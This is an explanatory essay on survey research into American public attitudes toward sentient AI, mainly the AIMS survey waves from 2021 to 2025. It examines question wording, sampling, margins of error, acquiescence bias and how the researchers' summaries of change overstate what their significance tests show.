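# Survey evidence on public moral concern for sentient AI

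## Sentience, moral concern and how public opinion is sampled

Since 2021, researchers and pollsters have asked the public what people would owe to an artificial intelligence that could feel. Some studies are opinion polls with one or two questions on the subject. Others are long questionnaires, or experiments that vary the wording between groups of respondents. The longest series is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, ran its main rounds with American adults in 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

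Surveys record what people say they think about sentient AI, but they can't settle whether a machine feels anything. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) use "public opinion" only in this sense in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, their report on the 2021 wave. They wanted a baseline for measuring later changes in attitude. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) add a practical reason for asking, because they expect public opinion to affect both how capable AI becomes and how safe it is.

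### What the questions measure

The AIMS questionnaire defines sentience for respondents as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". Sentience in this sense is separate from intelligence, so a chess program can beat every human player and feel nothing. The questionnaire also defines "robots/AIs" very broadly, to include robots, virtual copies of human brains and problem-solving programs, with or without a body, whether or not they exist today. Two people who choose the same answer may therefore be thinking of different things, such as a chatbot and an android from a film.

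A being that can suffer has something at stake in how others treat it. Giving it moral consideration means treating its interests as mattering for its own sake. For example, people protect a museum vase for the sake of its owner and the public, but they may also protect a dog for the dog's sake. A person's moral circle is the set of beings to whom they give moral consideration. The 2021 AIMS questionnaire included a statement about the moral circle without defining the term, as Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge, so respondents had to interpret it themselves.

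Surveys on this subject measure five attitudes that are easy to run together:

- **Belief that some AI is sentient now.** AIMS respondents answer yes, no or not sure. The question is one of fact, and an answer to it implies nothing about how anyone should treat the AI.
- **Concern about suffering.** This is a moral judgement about what people do to an AI. An AIMS statement reads "Torturing sentient robots/AIs is wrong".
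- **Support for welfare rules.** Here the respondent moves from private judgement to public policy, and backs standards that protect the well-being of sentient AIs. Such rules place duties on humans, as limits on the transport of livestock do.
- **Support for legal rights.** A right belongs to the AI itself, and somebody could enforce it on the AI's behalf. The AIMS wording is "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs".
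- **Support for legal personhood.** This is the status of holding rights or duties in law, which companies have as well as humans. Anthis and colleagues come closest to it with an item on whether people should "respect their personhood". The phrase lacks the word "legal", so some respondents may have had a moral status in mind.

A person can doubt that any current AI is sentient and still support some protections for sentient AI. Take an invented respondent, Dana, a veterinary nurse who does not think any present-day AI is sentient. When she reads that a sentient AI is one that can suffer, she agrees at once that torturing it would be wrong, since she thinks the same about every animal she treats. She also supports welfare standards. She hesitates over legal rights and chooses "somewhat disagree", because she pictures a software company going to court in the name of its own product. She rejects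 personhood outright because she does not want a machine to own property or take the blame in place of the firm that built it. Her answers are consistent, because her view on suffering concerns what people may do to a being and her view on personhood concerns who may act in law. A pollster who published only one of her answers could make her look like either a supporter or an opponent of sentient AI.

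Animal law already works much as Dana would like. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), a paper on how well countries are prepared for artificial sentience, treats the UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 as the most concrete legislative precedent for rules based on sentience. The Act recognises animals as sentient without making them legal persons. There is also some evidence that real respondents make the same distinction as Dana. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work by Lima and colleagues in which people supported protecting AI from cruelty but opposed giving it most rights.

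The line between rights and personhood is harder to defend. If a legal person is anything that can hold legal rights or duties, then granting an AI even one legal right makes it a legal person of a limited kind. But many respondents probably take "person" to mean "human being", so when a poll finds less support for personhood than for rights, the gap may come from the word as much as from any considered view of the law.

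### Questions about an AI that may not exist

Most of these questions are conditional. They concern what people would owe a sentient AI, so a respondent can answer them without believing that one exists. Sometimes the condition is explicit, as in the wording from Anthis and colleagues that begins "If a large language model develops the capacity to suffer" (a large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to write and converse). More often, AIMS uses the phrase "sentient robots/AIs", which implies the condition without an "if".

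Pauketat and colleagues deliberately avoided openly hypothetical statements because they wanted to ask the public identical questions for years and thought the meaning of such statements might change over time. They concede that the questionnaire probably implied that AI sentience was possible. Someone who thinks the idea absurd might still try to give a reasonable answer, and so be counted as a supporter of something they never expect to see. Respondents can choose "no opinion", though not everyone with doubts will.

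The condition that an AI be sentient matters because few respondents think any AI already meets it. In the AIMS wave of late 2024, 17% said that sentient AIs exist, 45% said that they do not and 38% were not sure, according to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026). High support for protecting sentient AI is therefore compatible with widespread doubt that any exists.

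A few AIMS questions do not specify that the AI is sentient. In one set, respondents say how much moral concern they think they should show for particular kinds of AI, including personal assistants, video game characters and factory robots. Someone who fully supports protecting sentient AI may feel no concern for a factory robot, so results from the two kinds of question do not belong on the same scale.

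### How a thousand people stand in for a country

A typical AIMS wave surveys about 1,100 of the more than 250 million adults in the United States. Whether they represent the whole adult population depends first on how the researchers find them. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) distinguishes two methods. For a probability-based panel, the pollster draws home addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers most of the population and invites the people reached to join. For an opt-in sample, people sign up themselves through advertisements, reward websites or panels that anyone can join.

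Researchers recruit and weight a nationally representative sample to match the adult population on traits such as age, sex, region, education and income. Survey companies often recruit by quota, deciding in advance how many people they need from each group and turning applicants away once that group is full. For the 2021 wave of AIMS, the polling company Ipsos set quotas on age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and income.

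Weighting then corrects the remaining imbalances. In the 2024 wave, people aged 18 to 34 made up 28.03% of the sample, compared with 29.31% in the census estimates. To correct for age alone, each of them would count as 29.31 ÷ 28.03, or about 1.05 people, while respondents aged 55 and over, who were slightly overrepresented, would each count as a little less than one. Correcting for age can upset the balance on education, and vice versa. AIMS uses the usual remedy, raking, in which a computer adjusts the weights for one trait after another and repeats the process until the weighted sample matches on all of them.

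Weighting some respondents more than others makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. Statisticians express this loss as a design effect. The 2021 wave had 1,232 respondents and a design effect of 1.308, which left an effective sample of 942. The 2024 wave had 1,099 respondents and a design effect of 1.07, which left an effective sample of 1,023.

A more serious limit of weighting is that it can balance only the traits that researchers include. If people who fill in online surveys for rewards are more at ease with technology than other people of the same age, income and schooling, the weights will not remove the difference. Such differences matter for attitudes to AI, as Pauketat and colleagues found when they gave the 2024 questionnaire to samples from two recruitment sources.

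### The margin of error

Even a perfectly random sample will differ a little from the population by luck. The margin of error describes how large that difference is likely to be. For a simple random sample, at the usual 95% level of confidence, it is

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) ÷ n )

where p is the share of people who give a certain answer, n is the number of people in the sample, and 1.96 is the multiplier that corresponds to 95%. Take 1,100 people, half of whom agree with a statement. Then p × (1 − p) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Dividing by 1,100 gives 0.000227, the square root of that is 0.0151, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0295, or about 3 percentage points. A result of 50% therefore points to a true figure somewhere between 47% and 53%. If pollsters drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would land within that distance of the truth, and the other five would miss by more.

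The margin of error is widest, at 3 points, when opinion splits evenly, and it falls to 1.8 points at 10% agreement. Doubling the sample to 2,200 reduces the 3-point margin only to 2.1. Margins are much larger for small groups within a sample. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for pollsters, gives the example of 200 people within a survey of 1,000, for whom the margin is 6.9 points.

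A comparison between two survey waves carries the uncertainty of both. The effective sample of 942 in 2021 gives a margin of error of 3.2 points. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) reports 1,109 for the 2023 wave, which gives a margin of 2.9 points. The margin for the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, about 4.3 points, so a shift from 50% to 53% on one question could easily be chance.

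The same report compares 93 items and scores between 2021 and 2023. Even if nothing had changed in the population, testing each at the 95% level would produce four or five significant differences by chance, on average. The team therefore applied a correction for multiple comparisons, which makes each test stricter to account for the number of tests.

This arithmetic assumes random selection, which AIMS does not use. Its respondents come from panels that people sign up for themselves, including iSay (the Ipsos panel), Dynata and Disqo. AAPOR holds that the margin of sampling error does not apply to opt-in surveys, and *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes the association as calling it "misleading" to report one. The 3-point margin that Anthis and colleagues give for AIMS is best read as a minimum, the error that would remain if the panels were as good as a random draw.

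Survey samples differ in how accurately they represent the public. Pew Research Center compared three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples with 28 government benchmarks on matters such as voting, health and work. The probability-based panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The opt-in samples overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points but came close on the 2020 presidential vote. Attitudes to sentient AI cannot be checked this way because there are no government benchmarks for them.

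### New people or the same people

AIMS surveys new people in each wave, whereas a panel study returns to the same people. Anthis and colleagues describe AIMS as "longitudinal", which can mislead because many researchers use that word only for studies that follow the same individuals.

Suppose that 40% of people support legal rights for sentient AI in one wave of a survey and 40% in the next. If each wave samples new people, nobody can tell whether opinion stood still or whether a tenth of the public moved towards rights while another tenth moved away. A panel study, which surveys the same people each time, would reveal the switching. It would also measure change more precisely, because it compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones. However, panels lose members over the years, and those who stay may begin to think about AI differently because researchers keep asking them about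 it. Fresh samples avoid both problems, but any change in the kind of people who sign up for online surveys can look like a change in public opinion.

### Public events between the waves

The first AIMS wave closed by 31 December 2021, and the second ran in April and May 2023. Three events that brought AI to wide public attention happened between the two waves.

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed that LaMDA, a chatbot he was working on, had become sentient. He had published transcripts of his conversations with it and said that it thought and felt like a human child. Prater (2022), in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*, reported on 12 June that Google had put him on leave. The company said it had found no evidence for the claim, and AI researchers rejected it almost unanimously, according to Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say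 the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, letting millions of people converse with a machine when before they had only read about doing so. It had a million users within five days, and about 14% of US adults had tried it by March 2023 (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*).

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people had signed by September. The letter dealt with the danger of AI to humans rather than the welfare of AI, and it appeared only weeks before fieldwork began for the second AIMS wave.

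AIMS had no main wave between December 2021 and April 2023, so its data cannot separate the effects of the LaMDA story, ChatGPT and the letter from one another or from anything else that changed in those sixteen months.

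## The AIMS survey: its design and the support it measures

Anthis and colleagues analyse 3,500 responses from three rounds of AIMS. The main waves of 2021 and 2023 had 1,232 and 1,169 respondents. Between May and July 2023 the Sentience Institute also ran a one-off supplement, mainly about AI safety and large language models, with 1,099 respondents.

Ipsos recruited the 2021 sample. Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues (2022) report in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) 2021* that they raised the target number of respondents because some groups were hard to reach, and that the sample still did not fully match the census on income and education. This probably explains why weighting reduced precision more in the 2021 wave than in the later rounds, whose design effects were only 1.05 (the main wave of 2023) and 1.02 (the supplement).

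### How the questionnaire works

The main questionnaire has six sections. The sections on the moral consideration of AI and its place in society come first, in random order, so about half the respondents read that AI may harm future generations before they say whether it deserves rights. Forecasts come next, followed by questions about animals and the environment, psychological tendencies and personal details.

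In the supplement, the researchers repeated the relevant definitions on the pages where respondents needed them and added a definition of large language models. As with "moral circle", they did not define "welfare", partly to limit how much respondents had to read.

For most statements, respondents choose from six answers: strongly disagree, disagree, somewhat disagree, somewhat agree, agree and strongly agree. The scale has no neutral midpoint, so people who lean slightly one way have to say which way. People with no leaning can choose a separate "no opinion" option.

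Many people do opt out. In 2021, according to Pauketat and colleagues, an average of 18% chose "no opinion" on statements about policies and activism for sentient AI, and 17% did so on statements about how people should treat it. The researchers handle these answers in two different ways:

- In the agreement share they leave them out. Pauketat (2022), in *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, gives 37.16% agreement with legal rights for sentient AI, and 14.49% with no opinion. Of all respondents, then, 0.3716 × 85.51, or about 32%, supported legal rights, 54% opposed them and 14% took no side.
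- In an index they count "no opinion" as the midpoint. The scale runs from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 7 for "strongly agree", with 4 reserved for "no opinion". Someone who answers "agree" (6), "somewhat disagree" (3) and "no opinion" (4) to three statements scores 4.33. The team preferred this to dropping people who skipped a question, because those people might differ from the rest. The cost is that a person who has never thought about the subject gets the same score as one who is evenly torn.

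The researchers included an attention check to catch people who click without reading. The version in the supplement looks like another statement about robots, but after some history of the word "robot" it reads, "If you read this, respond with 'Agree' for this item." A respondent who picks answers at random will usually fail, but one who agrees with every item will pass, so the check offers little protection against a habit of agreeing.

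The team preregistered all three rounds by filing its methods and planned analyses in a public registry, the Open Science Framework. Preregistration makes it harder to drop an awkward question or invent a hypothesis to suit the results. The 2021 record is slightly untidy because the team amended its October plan in December to adjust the sampling, and the amendment was not approved until January 2022, just after data collection had ended. The team also published the data and analysis code so others can check the work. This openness is useful because the Sentience Institute has a practical interest in the results. One of its stated aims for the 2021 wave was to learn whether it should put more resources into studying opposition to AI rights.

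### From respect to legal rights

Agreeing with some of the statements about sentient AI commits a person to much more than agreeing with others. The table shows the percentage of respondents who agreed with each statement in 2023, as reported by Anthis and colleagues, from highest to lowest. I have shortened the wording of the statements.

| Statement | Kind of commitment | Agreement share, 2023 |
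|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | Moral judgement | 71.1% |
| Scientific research needs safeguards for their well-being | Limit on researchers | 65.2% |
| Physically damaging them without their consent is wrong | Moral judgement | 65.1% |
| Welfare standards should protect their well-being | Public rules | 57.5% |
| A global ban should end their use for labour without their consent | Limit on everyday use | 47.9% |
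| They deserve inclusion in the moral circle | Moral judgement | 44.6% |
| A "bill of rights" should protect their well-being | Entitlement | 39.4% |
| They should have legal rights | Entitlement | 37.7% |
| I would consider joining a demonstration against their mistreatment | Personal action | 35.6% |

Support falls by more than 35 percentage points from top to bottom. Among people with an opinion, 71.1% agree that sentient AIs deserve respect and most accept rules to protect their well-being, but only 37.7% want to give them legal rights. At least about a third of respondents must therefore think, like Dana, the invented veterinary nurse, that sentient AIs deserve respect but should not have legal rights. This figure is approximate because different people chose "no opinion" on each statement.

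Differences in support are better explained by what respondents would have to give up than by whether a statement concerns private morality or public policy. Research safeguards are a policy, yet they win as much support as the moral judgement that damaging a sentient AI is wrong. Safeguards would require most people to give up nothing, whereas a ban on labour without consent would restrict the use of AI for work, which is the main reason for building it. Pauketat and colleagues suggested after the 2021 wave that the wording of the labour ban might lower its support, because people may not think "consent" applies to AI. But the statement about physical damage also mentions consent, and its agreement share is 17 points higher. The phrase "global ban" may put some people off the labour statement, though respondents are more willing to support a global ban on developing sentient AI.

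Fewer respondents agree that sentient AIs belong in the moral circle than support welfare standards, although agreeing requires no law and no money. Support therefore does not simply fall as the demands rise. At least 13% of respondents want standards to protect the well-being of beings they do not place in the moral circle. Some of them may not have understood the term. Others may have a consistent view, for example that cruelty to a lifelike machine is bad for the people who practise it, or that companies need rules whatever they are building. So support for welfare rules does not prove that a respondent gives AI moral consideration in the strict sense, for its own sake.

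Support for several neighbouring statements is too close to rank them. The shares for safeguards and for physical damage differ by a tenth of a point. Support for a bill of rights is 1.7 points higher than support for legal rights, but the researchers asked only respondents in the supplement about a bill of rights. The two figures therefore come from different samples, so the gap is well within the margin of error. The supplement's questions on moral consideration also came after questions on the risks of AI, which may have made respondents less supportive.

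The 35.6% of respondents in the table's last row agreed only that they "would consider" joining a demonstration, which is not a commitment to join one. Agreement percentages also count "somewhat agree" the same as "strongly agree", so they measure how many people agree with a statement but not how much they care.

### If a language model could suffer

In the supplement, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, asked about the kind of AI that had just become familiar to the public. Three statements began "If a large language model develops the capacity to suffer" and ended in different ways. The agreement shares were:

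- 67.9% that "we must ensure we don't cause unnecessary suffering";
- 56.9% that "we must pay more attention to their welfare";
- 50.4% that "we must respect their personhood".

The order resembles the one in the main questionnaire, with the demand to avoid cruelty on top. The first statement is a very mild moral claim, since it assumes that the model suffers and the word "unnecessary" allows any suffering that serves a purpose. Nearly a third of people with an opinion still disagreed, though some may have rejected the assumption that the model suffers.

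The result on personhood is more surprising. Among respondents with an opinion, 50.4% would respect the personhood of a language model that can suffer, while in the same sample only 39.4% supported a bill of rights for sentient AI. If respondents had understood personhood as a legal status that includes rights, the first figure should not exceed the second. They probably understood it as a call to treat the model decently. The "if" in the question may also have raised agreement, because it let people be generous about a situation they did not expect to arise. The result is therefore poor evidence that half of Americans would support legal personhood for AI, and with a margin of error of about 3 points, 50.4% is not clearly a majority.

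The supplement also reports how far respondents thought current language models had each of 14 capacities. Pauketat and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together, and found three groups. The first included rational and analytical thinking, understanding human values and being friendly with humans. The second consisted mostly of seeking power, having one's own motivations and deciding one's own goals. The third contained only having feelings and experiencing emotions. The groups accounted for 39%, 22% and 12% of the variation in the answers, respectively.

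Friendliness therefore grouped with reasoning, and had almost no connection to feeling once the analysis had separated the three groups. Someone can think a chatbot is clever and pleasant company but feels nothing. Pauketat and colleagues worry that people may use this separation to exclude AIs that do have feelings. But the public may be right to keep friendliness and feeling apart, since writing friendly sentences doesn't show that a program can suffer.

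### Which AIs people care about

AIMS measures moral concern for 11 kinds of AI. In 2023, exact digital copies of human brains received the most concern, with an average of 3.43 out of 5, and AI video game characters received the least, with 2.46.

These questions do not mention sentience, so respondents have to rely on their own assumptions about it. A copy of a human brain might well feel whatever the original felt, whereas few players think a video game character has feelings. The two ends of the ranking therefore fit the idea that people care about AIs in proportion to their likely capacity to suffer.

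The middle of the ranking fits that idea less well. Pauketat and colleagues compared all 11 kinds of AI with one another in the main wave of 2023 and found reliable differences in 50 of the 55 pairs. The five exceptions included an exact digital copy of an animal paired with each of an animal-like companion robot, a human-like shop robot and an AI personal assistant. If exactness matters, a copy of a dog's brain and body should be a far better candidate for suffering than a human-like shop robot. More than a thousand people rated every kind, so the test would probably have detected even a modest preference for the copied animal. Respondents seem to care about resemblance to humans as well as the capacity to feel.

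Social closeness may be part of the reason. The researchers also showed people pairs of circles that overlapped by different amounts and asked which pair best represented how connected each AI was to humans. In the 2021 wave, the kinds of AI that respondents saw as more connected to humans tended to receive more concern.

In 2023, the kind of AI a question asked about, such as a cleaning robot or an avatar, accounted for only about 5% of the variation in concern. Respondents' general attitudes predicted their answers better, because some people showed a good deal of concern for almost every kind of AI and others showed little for any.

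### Sentient AI, animals and the environment

A figure such as 44.6% for the moral circle is hard to judge in isolation, so the researchers gave the same people two matched statements about each of AI, animals and the environment. One says that the subject deserves to be included in the moral circle, and the other says that its welfare is one of the most important social issues in the world today.

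AI came last on both statements in 2021, and Pauketat and colleagues call its lower place on the moral circle statement both statistically significant and meaningful. In 2023 they again found significant differences between all three subjects on both statements. Whether a question was about AI, animals or the environment accounted for about 25% of the variation in answers on the moral circle and about 29% on the importance of welfare, compared with 5% for the different kinds of AI. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions use different scales, but people evidently distinguish much more between AI and the natural world than between one kind of AI and another.

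The wording of the moral circle statement favors AI, because it specifies "sentient robots/AIs" but says only "animals". Respondents know that the AI can suffer by definition, yet they still rank it lower. The welfare statement refers to "robots/AIs" without the word "sentient", so some people will have thought of machines with no welfare to protect.

People are also less settled in their views on AI. In 2021, about 4% had no opinion on the statements about animals and 5% on those about the environment, compared with 17% on the treatment of sentient AI. The researchers score these people as 4 on the 7-point scale. This probably raises AI's average on the welfare statement, because most people with an opinion disagreed with it.

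In the 2021 data, all the measures of moral consideration were positively correlated, so people who cared more about animals and the environment also tended to care more about AI. These results do not imply that concern for AI comes at the expense of concern for animals. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that concern for one kind of being may spill over to another. But the correlation would look the same if some people were more inclined to express concern about anything, and a survey taken at a single time cannot distinguish the two explanations.

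### Belief that AI is already sentient

In 2023, 18.8% of respondents said that some existing robots or AIs were sentient, 42.2% said that none were, and 39.0% were not sure. These are percentages of all respondents, because the question offered "not sure" instead of "no opinion".

The 18.8% figure calls for some caution because "robots/AIs" includes virtual copies of human brains, and a respondent may have a vague idea that some laboratory has one. Even in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, 18.06% said yes.

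People's answers about sentient AI depend on the form of the question. Asked in 2021 whether AI sentience could ever be possible, 34.82% of the Americans surveyed said yes, 23.65% said no and 41.53% were not sure. Yet the same sample put the likelihood of AI being sentient within 100 years at 59.97% on average, so many of those who were "not sure" must have given a fairly high percentage. People who gave a number of years mostly expected sentient AI within 20, although that figure leaves out anyone who thought it would never happen.

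### What the researchers expected

Before the 2021 wave, Sentience Institute researchers recorded predictions for 77 results, each as an 80% credible interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. If they had judged their uncertainty well, about 62 of the 77 results would have fallen inside their intervals, but only 53 did. Of the 24 misses, 18 were higher than predicted and 6 were lower.

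Four people made predictions, but two of them counted only "agree" and "strongly agree" as agreement. The published comparison uses the other two, whose definition matched the report's. That is a reasonable choice, though it means the score is based on two people's predictions.

Users of Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, made the same kind of error by a wider margin. In March 2022, before the results were public, the Sentience Institute invited them to predict five of the answers, and between 30 and 47 people forecast each one. Their median prediction for agreement with legal rights was 14.8%, and the result was 37.16%. For the statement that the welfare of AIs is one of the most important social issues in the world today, they predicted 3.67%, and the result was 30.31%.

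Pauketat concludes that forecasters generally underestimated the public's moral and social consideration of sentient AI. That may be true, but forecasters also underestimated agreement with two statements unfavorable to AI. These were that AI may harm future generations (65.7% predicted, 69.22% in the survey) and that developing sentient AI should be banned, where agreement was more than twice the forecast. The only prediction that was too high was for the question of whether AI sentience is possible, which was also the only one of the five questions with the answers "yes", "no" and "not sure".

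The survey found more agreement than forecasters expected on all four statements that people could agree with, whether or not the statement favoured AI. Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire presents, would produce this pattern. The result on AI welfare looks especially suspicious. It is hard to believe that three in ten Americans with an opinion in 2021 ranked the welfare of robots among the most important issues in the world, next to war or poverty. The forecasters' 4% may be closer to what people would have said if asked to name such issues themselves.

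Pauketat and colleagues consider this danger in their report on the 2021 wave. They are somewhat reassured that respondents also endorsed less kindly statements, such as that AI should be subservient to humans. This is good evidence against the suspicion that people were trying to look compassionate, but it doesn't rule out a tendency to agree with any statement, which would raise support for kind and unkind statements alike.

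However, more than 60% of respondents with an opinion rejected legal rights in both 2021 and 2023, and a general habit of agreeing cannot explain why respect scored 33 points higher than rights on the same answer scale. If the habit inflates agreement with each statement by a similar amount, the table still ranks the statements correctly but overstates support for each. After a 10-point correction, respect (71.1%) would probably keep its majority, but welfare standards (57.5%) would lose theirs.

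## What changed between 2021 and 2025

Americans attributed more mind to AI in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, than at the end of 2021, and expressed more concern for particular kinds of AI. Their support for protections or legal rights for sentient AI did not increase. These findings come from questions that AIMS asked in both of its main waves.

### Answers before and after ChatGPT

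Answers to four of the repeated questions show how little general attitudes changed. The first three rows give the percentage who agreed, and the last gives the percentage of all respondents who answered yes.

| Question | Late 2021 | Spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 74.9% | 71.1% |
| They deserve inclusion in the moral circle | 48.3% | 44.6% |
| They should have legal rights | 37.2% | 37.7% |
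| Some existing AIs are sentient | 18.1% | 18.8% |

Between 2021 and 2023, agreement with the statements about respect and the moral circle fell by almost 4 points each, but chance could explain both falls. About 17% of respondents in 2021 had no opinion on statements of this kind. If the proportion was similar in 2023, the effective samples were roughly 780 and 920 people, and the margin of error for the difference is about 4.2 points for respect and 4.8 points for the moral circle. Still, agreement with either statement is unlikely to have risen by much.

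Measured support for legal rights was almost unchanged, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points for the comparison. The true change could be anywhere from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 5. The survey could therefore easily have missed a small shift in opinion on rights after ChatGPT, though it would have detected a large one.

Agreement shares exclude people with no opinion, so they can also hide a change in how many people have one. In 2021, 14.5% of respondents had no opinion on legal rights, so supporters made up about 32% of everyone surveyed. If publicity around ChatGPT had cut the share with no opinion to 10% by 2023, a 37.7% agreement share would represent 34% of everyone. Support in the whole population would then have grown by 2 points while the published figure barely moved.

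The clearest increase was in mind perception. AIMS asks how far, on a scale from 0 to 100, current AIs can experience emotions, have feelings, think analytically and be rational, and averages the answers into an index. The index rose significantly between the waves, and in their report on the 2023 wave Pauketat and colleagues single out the belief that current AIs can think analytically. The index would rise even if people changed their minds only about thinking and not about feeling. That would fit the last row of the table, where the share who believe that some AI is already sentient hardly changed. After a few months of ChatGPT, people seem to have thought that AI was cleverer, without becoming more likely to think that it could suffer.

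Average concern for 11 particular kinds of AI also rose significantly, according to Anthis and colleagues. Pauketat and colleagues tested each kind separately and named only the animal-like companion robot as showing a significant rise.

### One set of answers, two summaries

In September 2023, Pauketat and colleagues described public opinion as "largely consistent" with 2021. Only nine of their 93 comparisons between the waves were statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2025 conference paper that mind perception and moral concern had "significantly increased". The two teams overlap almost entirely, with Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis on both, and they used the same two main waves. Their conclusions differ because they tested the answers and described the results differently.

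Anyone who tests many comparisons has to decide how many false alarms to tolerate. Both publications control the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of "significant" findings that are really flukes. In the usual procedure, the researcher ranks the comparisons by p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed in the population. Each comparison then has its own threshold:

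threshold = (rank ÷ number of comparisons) × false discovery rate

The researcher finds the last comparison on the list whose p-value is below its threshold, and accepts that one and everything above it. With 93 comparisons and the usual rate of 5%, the top comparison needs a p-value below about 0.0005, and the tenth needs one below 0.0054. A result of p = 0.03, which would be significant in a study with a single question, is unlikely to pass. The comparisons that do pass are more trustworthy, since at a rate of 5%, on average only about 0.5 of every nine significant findings should be false. Anthis and colleagues used a rate of 10% and also required p < 0.05, accepting more risk of false positives in order to miss fewer real changes.

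Averaging several questions into an index also makes a small, widespread change easier to detect. In a hypothetical case, concern for each of the 11 kinds of AI rises by the same small amount, giving every question a p-value of 0.046. If people's answers about any two kinds have a correlation of 0.5, the average of the 11 varies only about 74% as much from person to person as a single answer does, because some of the quirks in individual answers cancel out. The p-value for the same rise in the average is then about 0.007.

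Whether a p-value of 0.007 counts as significant depends on the list of comparisons it belongs to. If it ranks tenth among 93 comparisons, at a false discovery rate of 5%, it just misses its threshold of 0.0054. If it ranks third among seven indices, at a rate of 10%, it easily meets its threshold of 0.043. The real data look similar. Pauketat and colleagues noticed that raw scores for other kinds of AI, including complex language algorithms, had risen without reaching significance, and an index is good at detecting a set of small rises in the same direction.

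The stricter test is not automatically better. The AIMS team defined its indices in 2021, before there was any change to find, so it could not have cheated by grouping whichever questions happened to move. The count of nine is also a slightly misleading measure of how much changed, because the 93 comparisons include both single questions and the indices built from them. The belief that AI can think analytically, for example, counts once as a question and again as a quarter of the mind perception index. Three other results that the 2023 report lists as significant have little to do with concern for AI. People felt more threatened by it, had seen more stories and news about it, and thought sentient AI more likely to arrive within 100 years.

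The label is a more serious problem, because the index that rose is called "AI Moral Concern" but its questions do not mention sentience or well-being. The abstract reports an increase in "moral concern for AI well-being", which readers will probably take to mean growing support for protecting AIs that can suffer. AIMS measures that support with two other indices, and neither changed significantly. One averages six statements about the treatment of sentient AI, including statements on respect and torture, and the other averages nine statements about protective policies and activism.

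The first version of the paper, from July 2024, made the misreading almost unavoidable because its abstract illustrated the significant increase with two unsuitable examples. Anthis and colleagues cited the 71% who agreed that sentient AI deserves respect and the 38% who supported legal rights. Both figures are correct for 2023, but agreement on respect had fallen since 2021, and support for legal rights had risen by half a point.

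The following table sets out which summary suits which questions.

| Questions | Change from 2021 to 2023 | Better summary |
|---|---|---|
| Mental capacities of current AIs | Significant rise in both analyses | "Significantly increased" |
| Concern for 11 kinds of AI | Significant rise as an index; one kind named as significant alone | "Significantly increased", by a more lenient test |
| Treatment of sentient AI | No significant change | "Largely consistent" |
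| Protective policies and legal rights | No significant change | "Largely consistent" |
| Belief that some AI is sentient now | No significant change | "Largely consistent" |

Two summaries describe a broader rise in moral concern than the tests justify. Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety AIMS 2023 and 2021 summary*, a short online forum post, reports significant increases in moral concern without mentioning that support for protections did not change. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, a review of the institute's work, also says that moral concern for AI welfare increased significantly from 2021 to 2023.

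The forum post and the September 2023 report also give different results for when people expect sentient AI to arrive. According to the post, two single questions showed significantly shorter timelines in 2023. In the September report, Pauketat and colleagues found a significant rise in the estimated likelihood of sentient AI within 100 years, but no significant change in the expected number of years until it arrives. The median answer fell from 10 years to 5, although the same passage gives the reduction as three years.

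Part of that drop may come from the answer codes, the only thing the researchers changed in the questionnaire between the waves. In 2021 respondents typed 0 if they thought AI would never be sentient and -1 if they thought it already was. In 2023 the codes were reversed. In 2021, people who thought AI was already sentient and didn't read the instructions closely may have typed 0 to mean zero years. They would have been recorded as thinking sentient AI impossible, and the researchers left such people out of the median. In 2023 the same answer would have counted as zero years and lowered the median. Nobody knows how many people made this mistake in 2021, but it would shorten the apparent timeline even if opinion had not changed.

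### Real machines and imagined ones

Answers to the mind perception questions changed for a reason that has little to do with moral attitudes. The 2021 questions were about the robots and AIs "that exist in 2021", and the 2023 questions were about the AIs that existed by then. A respondent who gave AI a low score for analytical thinking in 2021 and a higher one after using ChatGPT may have been responding to the better technology. The statements about sentient AI, however, describe a being that can suffer by definition, and a better chatbot does not change what that being would deserve.

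The questions about kinds of AI are a mixed case, because some kinds, such as personal assistants, became more capable between the waves, while others, such as exact digital copies of human brains, remained imaginary. If experience of ChatGPT had been the main cause of the rise in concern, the largest and clearest increase should have been for complex language algorithms, the item that best describes ChatGPT. Instead, the increase that passed the strict test on its own was for robot pets. The publicity may have made people more sympathetic towards machines in general, or the robot pet result may be due to chance, since it was one of 93 comparisons.

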